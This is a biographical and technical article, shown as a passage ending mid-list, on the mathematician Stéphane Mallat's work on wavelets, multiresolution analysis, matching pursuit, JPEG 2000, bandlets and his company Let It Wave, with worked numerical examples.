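# Stéphane Mallat: his career and work, from wavelets to the data science chair at the Collège de France

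## Education and doctorate, 1981–1988: from image processing to a general theory of wavelets

Stéphane Mallat, a French applied mathematician, was born in Suresnes, near Paris, in 1962. As a doctoral student in the 1980s, he developed a general theory and a fast algorithm for wavelets, a family of mathematical tools for describing sounds and images. He has held the data science chair at the Collège de France, a public research and teaching institution in Paris, since 2017. He now models neural networks "to explain the foundations of artificial intelligence", as the Collège wrote in *Mathematician Stéphane Mallat awarded the 2025 CNRS Gold Medal* (2025).

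### Paris and Philadelphia

As a boy, Mallat enjoyed mathematics and making things. He recalled in CNRS Images' film *Médaille d'or 2025* (2025) that at about ten he would spend hours drawing plans for furniture and start cutting the boards the next day. According to his CV, he entered École Polytechnique, one of the most prestigious French engineering schools, in 1981 and graduated in 1984. After a year at the national telecommunications school, now Télécom Paris, he left in 1985 for a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia.

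Moving to America was an odd choice for a graduate of Polytechnique. The school ranks its students, and their rank influences which profession they enter. The first 150 in each class could count on a salary for life, as Burke explains in *The Mathematical Microscope*, an account of wavelets for general readers. The mathematician Yves Meyer, who taught at the school in those years but did not meet Mallat there, told Burke that Mallat found the system absurd. Meyer said that going to America meant "starting over from zero".

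Mallat's supervisor in Philadelphia was Ruzena Bajcsy, a pioneer of computer vision, which aims to make computers recognise what an image shows. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a million numbers, each between 0 for black and 255 for white. Bajcsy proposed that he look for the information in these numbers by changing the image's resolution, according to CNRS News' *Stéphane Mallat, a pioneer bridging mathematics and computer science* (2025).

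Mallat (1989), in *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition*, gave good reasons to think resolution matters in interpreting images. The brightness of a single pixel reveals little because it depends on the lighting. Contrast with the surrounding pixels is more informative, but the size of the surrounding area has to suit the size of the object. Objects in one picture differ greatly in size, so nobody can choose the best resolution in advance. Moreover, when a camera moves twice as close, everything in the picture doubles in size, so a program should treat all resolutions alike to interpret both pictures the same way. Mallat therefore wanted to know exactly what information an image gains each time its resolution doubles.

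### Fourier analysis and the first wavelets

A signal is any sequence or grid of measured numbers, such as a sound recording or an image. The standard tool for signals was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of sines and cosines and gives the amount of each frequency. Because sines and cosines go on forever, each amount depends on the entire signal. In Burke's example of a B-flat in a Bach prelude, the transform makes it easy to see that the note occurs, but the times when it sounds are hidden in how the waves reinforce and cancel one another. Meyer pointed out to her that an error in the last five minutes of an hour-long recording corrupts the whole transform.

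The windowed Fourier transform, which dates from the 1940s, cuts the signal into segments and analyses each separately. But the window has a fixed width. A narrow window locates sudden changes but misses low frequencies, while a wide one captures low frequencies but locates sudden changes poorly. This was a serious problem for images, where contours and other brief changes often matter more than the properties that stay constant across the picture, as Mallat (1998) later wrote.

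Jean Morlet, a geophysicist at the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, ran into the same limit when he analysed echoes from underground rock. He kept the number of oscillations constant and stretched or squeezed the whole shape, instead of filling a window of fixed width with faster and faster oscillations. This shape, called a wavelet, is a short oscillating function ψ whose integral is zero. Comparing the signal with copies ψ((t − x)/a)/a, where a sets the width and x the position, gives coefficients that measure how the signal varies at each scale and place, and that are zero where the signal is flat.

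People in Morlet's field told him this had to be wrong, since otherwise somebody would already know it. Alex Grossmann, a physicist in Marseille, listened, and in 1984 the two published a proof that the coefficients determine the signal exactly. The drawback was redundancy. Meyer notes in his introduction to Daubechies (2020), *Behind the Scenes of the Wavelet Revolution*, that a signal of N samples produces N² coefficients. The book collects letters that the Belgian mathematical physicist Ingrid Daubechies wrote to Meyer.

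Meyer himself came to the subject in 1984 over a photocopier at École Polytechnique, where a colleague handed him Grossmann and Morlet's paper, according to the International Mathematical Union's biography of him. By January 1985 he was in Marseille. That summer he constructed an orthonormal basis of wavelets, that is, a set of mutually perpendicular, unit-length building blocks from which one can build every signal in exactly one way. The blocks all come from a single smooth function by doubling and shifting:

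2^(j/2) ψ(2^j x − k), for all whole numbers j and k.

Burke relates that Meyer had set out to prove that no such basis could exist. Daubechies told the same story at a dinner and corrected the written version, the University of Washington's *The Wavelet Story*. She said that large parts of Meyer's computation cancelled for no apparent reason. Meyer's introduction includes the construction but doesn't mention any attempt to prove it impossible. The basis was hard to use because its wavelets tail off on both sides without ever ending.

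### Three days in Chicago

Mallat learned of Meyer's basis from a friend. According to Burke, he was on holiday in St. Tropez in the summer of 1986 when the friend mentioned Meyer's work, which sounded suspiciously familiar. According to Daubechies, the friend was a student of Meyer's who had been at college with Mallat, and the two were walking on the beach. Mallat suspected a link with the methods that vision researchers used to examine an image at several scales.

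Back in Philadelphia, Mallat pursued the idea for a few months. According to Burke, he then telephoned Meyer repeatedly while Meyer was giving a course at the University of Illinois at Urbana. Daubechies recounts that Mallat took a cheap flight from Philadelphia to Chicago. According to Meyer, they met in November 1986, when Mallat had just turned 24, at the University of Chicago. They worked for three days in the office of Antoni Zygmund, an eminent specialist in Fourier analysis, who let them use it freely. Meyer told Burke that he kept urging Mallat to see the Art Institute, but they never had time.

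When he arrived, Mallat told Meyer he had discovered that constructing an orthonormal wavelet basis follows the same algebraic rules as designing quadrature mirror filters. Engineers used these pairs of filters to split a speech signal into a low and a high frequency band, code each band separately, and then recombine them. Applying such a filter repeatedly produces a wavelet, but Meyer describes his own main contribution as warning that this procedure can diverge with some "bad" filters. The two could not characterise the filters that yield smooth wavelets, but they did work out the mathematical framework. Burke reports that Meyer, already a full professor, insisted that the resulting paper appear under Mallat's name alone.

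### Multiresolution analysis

The framework, multiresolution analysis, explains why a pair of filters should have anything to do with a basis. It is a nested series of ever finer approximations of a signal. Write V₀ for the set of all signals at resolution 1, with one sample per unit of length, V₁ for those at resolution 2, V₂ for those at resolution 4, and so on, with V₋₁ for resolution ½. Mallat requires four things of these sets, or spaces:

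- Every space contains the coarser ones, V_j ⊂ V_(j+1), because a fine approximation must hold all the information needed to compute a coarser one.
- The spaces differ only in scale: f(x) belongs to V_j exactly when f(2x) belongs to V_(j+1).
- Shifting a signal by one sample step leaves it in the same space.
- As the resolution grows, the approximations converge to the original signal, and as it falls to zero they vanish.

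The approximation of a signal at a given resolution is the member of that space closest to it.

Mallat's theory shows that a single function φ, the scaling function, generates the entire series. Its shifts φ(x − n) form an orthonormal basis of V₀, and squeezed or stretched copies do the same for the other spaces. Now φ belongs to V₀, and V₀ lies inside V₁, so φ must itself be a combination of the narrower functions that make up V₁. This is the scaling equation:

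φ(x) = √2 Σₙ h(n) φ(2x − n)

The numbers h(n) determine all of the infinitely many nested spaces. They are the weights of a filter, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours.

Only some lists will do. The shifts of φ have to remain perpendicular and of unit length, which forces the sum Σₙ h(n) h(n − 2k) to equal 1 when k = 0 and 0 for every other whole number k. Engineers prefer to write a filter in terms of frequency, as h(ω) = Σₙ h(n) e^(−inω), and in that form the requirement reads:

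|h(ω)|² + |h(ω+π)|² = 2

(Mallat's 1989 paper has 1 on the right-hand side of this equation because he scales the weights differently.) At frequency zero h equals √2, so it must be zero at π, the highest frequency that samples can represent. The filter therefore keeps slow variations and removes the fastest ones. Engineers imposed the same equation on their filters so that they could recombine the two bands.

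Conversely, Mallat showed how to construct a scaling function from a filter. If the weights satisfy the condition and die away fast enough, and h(ω) equals √2 at zero and is nonzero between 0 and π/2, then multiplying rescaled copies of h(ω)/√2 gives the Fourier transform of a valid φ. The nonzero requirement excludes filters such as two equal weights placed three samples apart. These weights satisfy the equation above, but their h(ω) is zero at π/3. The function they generate is flat over an interval of length 3, so its unit shifts overlap and cannot be perpendicular.

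The wavelet appears when one compares two resolutions. Going from V₀ to V₁ adds detail, and the signals that consist purely of this added detail form a space of their own, perpendicular to V₀. Mallat showed that the shifts of one function ψ are an orthonormal basis for it:

ψ(x) = √2 Σₙ g(n) φ(2x − n), with g(n) = (−1)ⁿ h(1 − n)

Reversing the order of the first filter's weights and flipping every other sign gives the second filter, g. Since any signal is the sum of its details at all resolutions, the stretched and shifted copies of ψ form an orthonormal basis for all signals of finite energy. Meyer's basis was one case of this construction, which explained the cancellations in his computation.

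The simplest case, named after the mathematician Alfréd Haar, predates all of this work. V₀ contains the signals that are constant between consecutive whole numbers, φ is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, and h has two weights, both 1/√2. The wavelet is +1 on the first half of the interval and −1 on the second. The filter condition holds because |h(ω)|² is 2cos²(ω/2) and |h(ω+π)|² is 2sin²(ω/2), which add up to 2. Mallat objected that Haar's wavelet is discontinuous, while many applications need a smooth one.

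### The fast wavelet transform

Mallat's algorithm, the fast wavelet transform, uses the same two filters to decompose a signal of N samples. It applies h and keeps every second value, which gives the approximation at half the resolution. It also applies g to the original samples and keeps every second value, which gives the wavelet coefficients, the detail missing from that approximation. It then repeats both operations on the coarser approximation alone.

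With Haar's filters, this takes only simple arithmetic. For the signal 9, 7, 3, 5, the averages of the pairs are 8 and 4, and half the differences are (9 − 7)/2 = 1 and (3 − 5)/2 = −1. Repeating the step on 8 and 4 gives the average 6 and the half-difference 2. The transform is then 6, 2, 1, −1, which consists of an overall level, one coarse detail and two fine ones. Adding and subtracting the details recovers the signal exactly: 6 ± 2 gives 8 and 4, 8 ± 1 gives 9 and 7, and 4 ± (−1) gives 3 and 5.

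For an orthonormal basis, one divides the sums and differences by √2 rather than 2, and the coefficients become 12, 4, √2 and −√2. This scaling preserves energy, the sum of the squares, which is 164 for both the original samples and the coefficients.

If each filter has L weights, each output number takes L multiplications. For a signal of N samples, the first round produces N numbers, half of them approximations and half details, the next round N/2, and the one after it N/4. The sum N + N/2 + N/4 + … stays below 2N, so the whole transform takes fewer than 2LN multiplications, and a signal twice as long takes twice the work. By comparison, the fast Fourier transform, the 1965 algorithm that made Fourier analysis practical on computers, takes a number of steps proportional to N log N. The wavelet transform also returns only N coefficients, whereas Morlet's version returned N².

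For images, Mallat applied the filters along the rows and then the columns. This yields three sets of details at each resolution, which respond to horizontal edges, vertical edges and corners. When he tried it on a white square against a black background, the large coefficients lay along the square's outline.

Mallat wrote up the theory quickly. Daubechies had one of his papers by February 1987, and in May Mallat's department issued Mallat (1987), *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition*, as a technical report. He completed his doctoral thesis, *Multiresolution representations and wavelets*, in 1988. The two main papers appeared in 1989. The revised *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition* came out in July in a computer vision journal of the IEEE, the engineers' professional society. It omits most of the proofs and discusses image coding, texture recognition and fractals.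 In September the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* published *Multiresolution Approximations and Wavelet Orthonormal Bases of L2(R)*, in which Mallat proves that a single periodic function, the filter written in terms of frequency, characterises a multiresolution analysis. He also works out how fast the approximation errors shrink.

### Who contributed what

Vision researchers used image pyramids before Mallat developed his wavelet theory. Peter Burt and Edward Adelson blurred an image, kept a fraction of the pixels, stored the difference from the original and repeated the process. James Crowley developed a similar scheme. Mallat cited this work in 1989 and described its shortcomings. The levels of Burt's pyramid overlap in content, so one cannot tell whether a similarity between two levels comes from the image or from the method. The pyramid also does not distinguish edges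 by direction, and it stores about a third more numbers than the image has pixels. Mallat's algorithm keeps the pyramid structure but removes the redundancy. In his 1996 tutorial *Wavelets for a Vision*, Mallat included David Marr, Jan Koenderink and Azriel Rosenfeld among the others who had seen the need for multiscale analysis before wavelets were named.

The engineers who designed quadrature mirror filters had even more of the algorithm, since they knew how to filter, discard every second value and reconstruct the signal. They lacked the link to functions and bases, so they could not tell what their filters produced after many repetitions. Marie Farge, who used wavelets to study turbulence, told Burke that the existing techniques were "tricks that had been cobbled together" and that Mallat helped the engineers see there were theorems behind them. Meyer, himself an analyst, concludes that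 "analysts should be modest" because orthonormal wavelet bases had already existed under the engineers' name for them.

Meyer contributed more than the single name on the paper suggests. His basis was the first smooth and well-localised one to become widely known, and he also had part of the general structure. In July 1986, months before Chicago, Daubechies wrote to him about the operators that approximate a signal at successive scales, and noted that the details at one scale are the difference between two such approximations, "as you showed me". So Meyer already had the idea of a wavelet as a difference between resolutions. Mallat seems to have gone further by starting from the nested spaces instead of one particular basis, seeing that a filter describes every such construction, and deriving an algorithm from it.

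The estimate of 2LN multiplications assumes filters with a small, fixed number of weights, but the smooth wavelets known in 1986 needed infinitely many, so in practice programmers had to cut them off somewhere. Daubechies solved this problem early in 1987 with wavelets of compact support, meaning that they are exactly zero outside a finite interval. In her *Letter to Yves Meyer, March 12, 1987*, Daubechies (1987) explained that a vision researcher in New York had given her Burt's work, which she read a few days before Mallat's paper arrived. She saw that Mallat's algorithm rests on just two equations relating the filters, asked whether finite lists of numbers could satisfy them without coming from a known wavelet, and found that they could.

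The harder task was to find lists of filter coefficients for which repeated reconstruction, starting from a single 1, converges to a continuous curve. Daubechies did this by requiring the filter to have a high-order zero at the highest frequency. She had first read Mallat's work hastily and mistaken his filter condition for a statement about symmetry. When he corrected her, she recognised it as the condition she had derived herself. She also proved that no compactly supported orthonormal wavelet except Haar's is symmetric, which is why the JPEG 2000 image standard later used wavelets that are not strictly orthogonal.

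Ten years later Meyer discussed these debts in a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. He wrote that, historically, Daubechies's construction belongs to Mallat's programme, but that a large gap separated the formalism he and Mallat had developed from what she achieved. Mallat's algorithm "was not the starting point", he wrote, though it was an ingredient. In her 1987 letters to Meyer, Daubechies had described Mallat's work as somewhat closer to her starting point. She told him in February that the arrival of Mallat's paper had set her thinking about orthonormal bases, and in March that she had started from the discrete algorithm. The two accounts are compatible if one separates the equations, which she took from Mallat's algorithm, from the proof that finite filters can yield smooth wavelets. That proof was hers, and it answered the question about good filters that Meyer and Mallat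 had left open in Zygmund's office.

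## New York and École Polytechnique, 1988–2001: sparse representations and image compression

In 1988 Mallat moved to New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, where he was an assistant professor and then a tenured associate professor of computer science. In 1992 he obtained his habilitation in mathematics, which qualifies academics in France to supervise doctorates, at the University of Paris-Dauphine. He spent the spring of 1994 as a visiting professor in Tel Aviv and the autumn at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

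According to his CV, Mallat became a professor of applied mathematics at École Polytechnique in 1995 and left his post at Courant in 1996. Some official biographies date his time at Courant to 1995–98, which cannot be right, since he was already publishing from there in 1993. He later chaired the Polytechnique department, from 1999 to 2002 according to his CV and from 1998 to 2001 according to most other sources.

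### Edges and singularities

Mallat's early work at Courant examined how to detect edges from wavelet coefficients. A large coefficient at a single scale may come from an edge or from noise, so Mallat and his doctoral students Sifen Zhong and Wen-Liang Hwang followed the peaks of the wavelet transform from coarse scales to fine ones. With Morlet's ψ((t − x)/a)/a, the peak at a sudden step keeps its height as the width a shrinks. At a kink, where only the slope jumps, the peak shrinks in proportion to a, and at an isolated spike it grows like 1/a. The rate at which the peak's height changes thus identifies the type of singularity, a point where the signal is not smooth. As Mallat explains in *A Wavelet Tour of Signal Processing* (2009), one can also reconstruct a precise approximation of an image from these peaks.

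### Sparse representations and dictionaries

Representing a whole image by a few peaks is an example of a sparse representation, a description that uses few building blocks. Sparse representations became Mallat's main subject. CNRS News reported that he compared the idea to building a house from as few Lego bricks as possible while being free to choose their shapes.

In an orthonormal basis, it is easy to find the best approximation that uses a given number of coefficients. The squared error equals the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients, so one keeps the largest. Mallat compared two ways of keeping 4,096 of the 65,536 wavelet coefficients of a 256 by 256 pixel image. Keeping the coarsest coefficients, which lowers the resolution everywhere, gave an error of 1.4% of the image's energy. Keeping the largest reduced the error to 0.5%, because they put the detail near the edges.

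No single basis does this well for every signal. A recording of 1,000 samples that is silent except for one click needs only one block in the basis of individual samples. In the Fourier basis it needs all 1,000 frequencies in equal amounts, because the waves have to cancel everywhere except at the click. A steady tone at one of the Fourier frequencies needs at most a sine and a cosine in the Fourier basis, but nearly all of the individual samples in the other. A recording of a click and a tone together therefore needs many blocks in either basis, but three are enough if they can come from both.

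Such an enlarged collection is called a dictionary. Mallat compares it to natural language, where a richer vocabulary allows shorter sentences. But a signal now has many descriptions instead of one, and the best is hard to find. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) state in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known fast algorithm always solves it.

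### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, settled for a good description instead of the best one. Zhifeng Zhang was another of Mallat's doctoral students. Their algorithm, matching pursuit, keeps track of a residual, the part of the signal it has not yet described:

1. Set the residual R₀ equal to the signal f.
2. Compute the correlation ⟨R₀, b⟩ of the residual with every block b in the dictionary. All blocks have length 1. Choose the block b₀ whose correlation is largest, ignoring the sign.
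3. Subtract that block's contribution: R₁ = R₀ − ⟨R₀, b₀⟩ b₀.
4. Repeat with R₁, R₂ and so on until the residual is small enough.

What remains after each subtraction is perpendicular to the block just chosen, so Pythagoras's theorem applies at every step. After M steps the energies add up exactly:

‖f‖² = ⟨R₀, b₀⟩² + ⟨R₁, b₁⟩² + … + ⟨R_(M−1), b_(M−1)⟩² + ‖R_M‖²

This holds even if the chosen blocks are not perpendicular to one another. If the dictionary can build every signal of a given length, the residual also loses at least a fixed proportion of its energy at each step, so the method converges, but that proportion can be very small for long signals.

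The algorithm can decompose the vector (3, 2) using a dictionary of three blocks, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Their correlations with the vector are 3, 2 and 5/√2 ≈ 3.54, so the algorithm chooses the diagonal first. Subtracting its contribution, (2.5, 2.5), leaves (0.5, −0.5). The diagonal's correlation with this residual is zero, and those of the other two blocks, 0.5 and −0.5, tie in absolute value. Choosing (1, 0) leaves (0, −0.5), and a third step with (0, 1) leaves nothing. The energies of the three contributions are 12.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to the vector's energy, 3² + 2² = 13.

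But two blocks would have been enough, since (3, 2) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 2 times (0, 1). The algorithm used three because it chose the best first step without regard to later ones. Without (0, 1) in the dictionary, the algorithm never finishes. It alternates between the diagonal and (1, 0), halving the remaining energy each time, although these two blocks can also produce (3, 2) exactly.

### Two responses to the greedy choice

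Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, illustrated this flaw with two vectors in a plane. After each new choice, their method recomputes the coefficients of all the blocks chosen so far, so that the residual is perpendicular to each of them. In the example, it still chooses the diagonal first. When it adds (1, 0), it changes the diagonal's coefficient from 3.54 to 2√2 ≈ 2.83 and gives (1, 0) the coefficient 1, finishing in two steps. With a finite dictionary, the method never needs more steps than there are blocks.

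The extra computation is not always worthwhile. In one of their tests, orthogonal matching pursuit took fewer steps but needed three to eight times as much computation as the plain version to reach the same accuracy. In another, where three of the dictionary's 351 wavelets were enough to produce the signal exactly, the plain version needed about 20 times as much computation as the orthogonal one.

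Mallat and Zhang share credit for the orthogonal version with Pati and his colleagues. Mallat writes that he and Zhang introduced both the plain and orthogonal versions in Zhang's thesis, but that reviewers removed the orthogonal one from the 1993 paper. Pati and his colleagues worked from a 1992 preprint of that paper and presented their version at a conference in November 1993, a month before the paper appeared. Mallat describes their proposal as independent.

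Basis pursuit replaces step-by-step choice with a single minimisation. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, first published in 1998, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) consider all exact descriptions of a signal and choose the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. For (3, 2), this sum is 3 + 2 = 5 with the two perpendicular blocks and about 4.54 with matching pursuit. The minimum, 2√2 + 1 ≈ 3.83, uses the diagonal and (1, 0). Computers can minimise this sum by solving a standard optimisation problem, whereas directly minimising the number of blocks is NP-hard.

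Chen and colleagues call matching pursuit "myopic". In their test on a signal made of two tones very close in frequency, it first chose a frequency in between and then used its later steps to correct the mistake, while basis pursuit found both tones. They also describe a signal made of ten blocks for which even orthogonal matching pursuit chooses all the wrong blocks in a dictionary of 1,024 before any of the right ten. That dictionary is artificial, built so that each wrong block resembles the whole signal more closely than any right one does. Basis pursuit, however, requires solving a large optimisation problem, with 212,992 unknowns for a signal of 8,192 samples in one common dictionary.

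Matching pursuit remained useful because it takes little computation and its first choices are usually good. Mallat applied it to a recording of the word "greasy", using a dictionary of short oscillations of many lengths and frequencies. The recording had 5,782 samples, and 250 oscillations captured about 97% of its energy and sounded good when combined. When he added noise until the speech had only 1.4 times the noise's energy, the algorithm found 76 oscillations that stood out from the noise. Rebuilding the signal from these alone raised the ratio to 4.8. Medical researchers have since used the method to study brain recordings and the onset of epileptic seizures.

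The idea had forerunners, including a statistical method called projection pursuit. Chen and colleagues took the terms "dictionary" and "atom" (a single block) from Mallat and Zhang. Mallat traces "atom" back to the physicist Dennis Gabor, who used it in 1946.

### JPEG 2000

The best-known application of wavelets is the image format JPEG 2000. It compresses an image by applying a wavelet transform, quantizing the result and then coding it. The transform makes most of the numbers representing the image small, without reducing how many there are.

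Quantizing means rounding the coefficients to multiples of a chosen step. The signal 9, 7, 3, 5 from the Haar example has the orthonormal coefficients 12, 4, √2 and −√2. With a step of 4, they round to 3, 1, 0 and 0 steps. The decoder multiplies these by 4 and inverts the transform, which gives 8, 8, 4, 4. The squared error is 4, which equals the energy of the two coefficients that became zero. A larger step produces more zeros and a worse picture.

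The last stage, coding, turns the rounded numbers into as few bits as possible. Mallat shows that for sparse signals, most of the bits record which coefficients are not zero. In images, the nonzero coefficients cluster along edges and in textured regions, and a good coder uses this pattern to save bits.

The original JPEG format of 1992 has the same three stages, but it cuts the image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each with cosines. The borders of the squares become visible under heavy compression. JPEG 2000 avoids them by transforming the whole image or large tiles of it. The wavelet transform also separates the resolutions, so a program can read a small version of the picture from the beginning of a suitably arranged file.

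CNRS News fairly credits Mallat with a key algorithm behind JPEG 2000, but goes too far in writing that the global standard came about "under Mallat's leadership". The transform stage follows his fast algorithm and rests on the theory of multiresolution analysis, but the filters came from others. For ordinary compression, JPEG 2000 uses a pair that Albert Cohen, Ingrid Daubechies and Jean-Christophe Feauveau published in 1992. These filters are symmetric, which helps at the borders of an image. The coding stage is based on work by the engineer David Taubman, who coded small groups of coefficients separately, most significant bits first, so that one can cut a file short and still get the best picture for its size. The Joint Photographic Experts Group, the committee that had produced the original JPEG, compared competing proposals and issued the standard in 2000. It is not among the many committees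 listed on Mallat's CV.

JPEG 2000 was adopted where quality matters more than speed or convenience. Digital cinemas receive films as sequences of JPEG 2000 frames, and hospitals, libraries and satellite operators use the format for their archives. CNRS News also lists meteorological and astronomical databases among its uses. Ordinary JPEG stayed dominant on the web and in consumer cameras because it was already widely used, it needed less computation, and most web browsers never supported JPEG 2000.

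Matching pursuit met a similar obstacle in video. Ralph Neff and Avideh Zakhor developed a video coder based on it, and in 2002 the experts behind the MPEG-4 standard recognised it as the best realistic option for picture quality at a given file size. According to Mallat, the standard nevertheless kept the cosine transform because of "industrial priorities".

### *A Wavelet Tour of Signal Processing*

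Mallat's graduate textbook, *A Wavelet Tour of Signal Processing*, grew out of his courses in electrical engineering and applied mathematics. It appeared in January 1998, with a second edition in 1999 and translations into French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The book alternates between theorems about continuous functions and algorithms for finite lists of numbers. Computers handle only finite lists, so many engineers wondered why they should study continuous functions. Mallat answers that continuous functions make the ideas simpler. One can stretch a function and say how smooth it is, but stretching and smoothness have no clear meaning for a list of samples. He also published the software behind the book's figures, arguing that computational experiments should be as reproducible as any others.

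The third edition came out in 2009 with the subtitle *The Sparse Way*. Mallat prepared it with Gabriel Peyré, a former doctoral student, and rewrote much of the book around sparsity because wavelets were "no longer the central topic". They had become one tool among others, like the Fourier transform.

Two new chapters cover dictionaries and the recovery of signals from incomplete measurements. The latter includes compressive sensing, which Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and David Donoho had developed a few years earlier. They proved that if a signal of N samples can be built from only M elements of a known basis, a number of random measurements proportional to M log N is enough to recover it. Pursuit algorithms, first used to describe known signals, can reconstruct the unknown signal from these measurements.

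### Honours

Mallat received a paper award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society in 1990 and, in 1993, a Sloan fellowship in mathematics, an American award for young researchers. In 1997 he received the Blaise Pascal Prize in applied mathematics from the French Academy of Sciences and the Outstanding Achievement Award from SPIE, the society for optical engineering.

On 27 August 1998 he gave a plenary lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berlin, the discipline's main gathering. In *Applied Mathematics Meets Signal Processing* (Mallat, 1998), he argued that the long dominance of the Fourier transform had left little room for challenging new mathematics in signal processing. Until the 1970s, signals were mostly speech and other sounds. Engineers could model these well as Gaussian processes, a type of random signal for which linear methods are as good as any.

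Images needed a different model, and Mallat proposed a deliberately simple one that limits the total variation, the sum of all changes in brightness. Geometrically, the total variation is found by measuring, for each brightness level, the length of the contour around everything brighter, then adding up these lengths over all levels. For example, a white square on a black background, with black as 0 and white as 1, has a total variation equal to its perimeter. The model therefore describes images whose contours have finite length. For uniform textures, he preferred random models built on sparse representations.

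## Let It Wave and the turn to neural networks, 2001–2017

### Bandlets

Wavelets need few coefficients where an image is smooth but many along its contours. Each wavelet covers a roughly square patch, so representing a long contour takes many small ones, even if a few numbers would describe the curve itself. Mallat and his doctoral student Erwan Le Pennec therefore developed bandlets, which are elongated along the contours.

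Wavelets left room for improvement in representing contours. Each time the scale halves, twice as many wavelets straddle a contour, but the energy of each coefficient falls to a quarter, so each finer scale holds half as much of the contour's energy as the one before. Keeping M wavelets and dropping the finer scales therefore gives a squared error proportional to 1/M.

In *Sparse Geometric Image Representations With Bandelets* (2005), Le Pennec and Mallat compared covering the contour with wavelets to covering it with long, thin triangles. A piece of smooth curve of length 1/M fits into a triangle only about 1/M² wide, so with M triangles the squared error shrinks like 1/M². Using ten times as many triangles cuts the error a hundredfold, while using ten times as many wavelets cuts it only tenfold. But good triangulations are extremely hard to construct for natural images. Locating the edges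 first is also difficult, because lenses blur them and many sharp changes come from texture.

Bandlets rely instead on a geometric flow, a field of arrows showing the directions in which brightness changes smoothly. The transform works as follows:

1. Divide the image into squares, small enough near contours that each holds at most one piece of contour.
2. In each square with a contour, choose a flow parallel to it, and slide the columns or rows of pixels until the flow lines are straight.
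3. Apply a wavelet transform to the straightened square.
4. Apply a second wavelet transform to some of the resulting coefficients, along the flow lines only. Brightness hardly changes in that direction, so most of the results are close to zero and a few long blocks do the work of many short ones.

Squares without a contour keep ordinary wavelets. A more detailed flow follows the contours more closely but takes more numbers to store, so the algorithm searches for the division and flow that minimise the squared error plus a fixed penalty per stored number. For images whose contours and smooth regions can be differentiated α times, the error shrinks like 1/M^α. This holds even for blurred contours, and the algorithm does not require α in advance.

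In Le Pennec and Mallat's tests, bandlets compressed images and removed noise significantly better than wavelets did. Mallat later took the more cautious view that these first bandlets did not clearly improve on wavelets for most natural images. In *Bandlet Image Estimation with Model Selection*, Dossal, Le Pennec and Mallat (2008) proved that a later version removes faint noise almost as well as any method can, but only for a model of images without texture.

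### Let It Wave

In 2001 Mallat founded the company Let It Wave with Le Pennec and two of his former doctoral students, Christophe Bernard and Jérôme Kalifa. He was its chief executive until 2007. Kalifa (2023) recalls in *A data science startup* that the company began with consulting and relied on service contracts and a public grant. In February 2006 the investment firm Iris Capital led a €6 million funding round for products to improve the picture on high-definition televisions.

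One product converted standard television pictures to high definition by filling in pixels the camera never recorded. French television tested it on air, mixing converted footage with native high-definition pictures, according to Engadget's *Let It Wave's bandlet upconversion technology on the air in France*.

After the 2006 round, the company moved from professional video equipment to the consumer market and began designing chips for other firms to manufacture. New flat screens showed up to 120 images a second, but films have only 24, so a chip had to create four new images for every original. Existing chips computed a single motion for each pixel, while Let It Wave's method extended the geometric flow from images to video by searching for directions in space and time along which the video changes smoothly.

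Mallat described the end of Let It Wave in his *Open Letter to Valérie Pécresse* (2009), then the French minister for research and higher education. A chip company like his needs about €50 million before it breaks even. In late 2007, while it was trying to raise €15 million, several large chip makers approached it, including Intel, AMD and a Franco-Italian company that Mallat does not name. The founders wanted a French buyer. But the Franco-Italian company sent managers who had spent their whole careers there, while the American teams included start-up veterans, and after a few visits none of Let It Wave's managers wanted the French offer. During the talks, the Franco-Italian company bought a Californian competitor whose technology, according to Mallat, was known in the industry to be obsolete. He puts the cost of that mistake at more than $300 million. Mallat was a disappointed seller, and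 the other side's account may well differ.

The American chip company Zoran (2008) announced on 5 June 2008 that it would buy Let It Wave for up to $27.6 million in cash, including payments that depended on later results (earn-outs). Let It Wave had more than 40 employees, and Zoran kept them all.

Kalifa calls the company "a semi-success". Mallat similarly wrote that the story ended well for the investors, founders and staff, but was a partial failure for French industrial policy because the team and its technology went abroad. He told CNRS News that running a company had been exhilarating and in some ways like research, since entrepreneurs also have to be as excited as children about an idea that might collapse in a fortnight. But it made him realise how much he missed research and teaching.

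### The letter to the research minister

At a lunch, Pécresse had asked a group of mathematicians for their views on her reforms. Mallat replied with ten pages on why French research so rarely leads to French products. His main proposal was a seemingly minor tax break for companies that hire academics as consultants for at least a year, typically one day a week.

He argues that an academic may have the right technique for a company's technical problem, but needs six months or more to understand the problem well enough to choose it. During that time the company gets very little for its money. The existing research tax credit didn't help, because it gave companies the same subsidy for an academic as for a software developer, who is useful at once. Companies could get a larger subsidy by subcontracting research to a university, but they hesitated to do that with their core technology because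 they feared losing secrets and patents.

Mallat expected consulting to produce entrepreneurs too. Almost all the American colleagues he knew who had founded companies had worked as consultants first. He also wanted students to learn that they could found a company. He described a new course at École Polytechnique in which 40 students toured the school's laboratories, devised start-ups based on what they found and presented them to investors.

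The letter is harsher about several popular schemes:

- **CIFRE doctorates**, which a company co-finances and co-supervises. Mallat thought they joined the two worlds at their weakest link, a student with two supervisors who want different things. Many of these students, he wrote, end up trained as engineers rather than researchers. A company that then hires its own CIFRE student also gains no new techniques or contacts. He wanted far fewer of these grants, with the money going to doctorates based entirely in universities.
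- **Competitiveness clusters**, large joint projects of companies and universities. He accepted them where researchers must share expensive equipment, such as brain scanners. In much of computing, where the main cost besides salaries is computers, he considered them too heavy. He had more faith in chance meetings like those over coffee and cake in the lounge at Courant.
- **Companies' scientific councils**, on which he had sat himself. Visiting professors can't grasp a company's problems in a day or two, so they tend to approve what the technical director has already decided.

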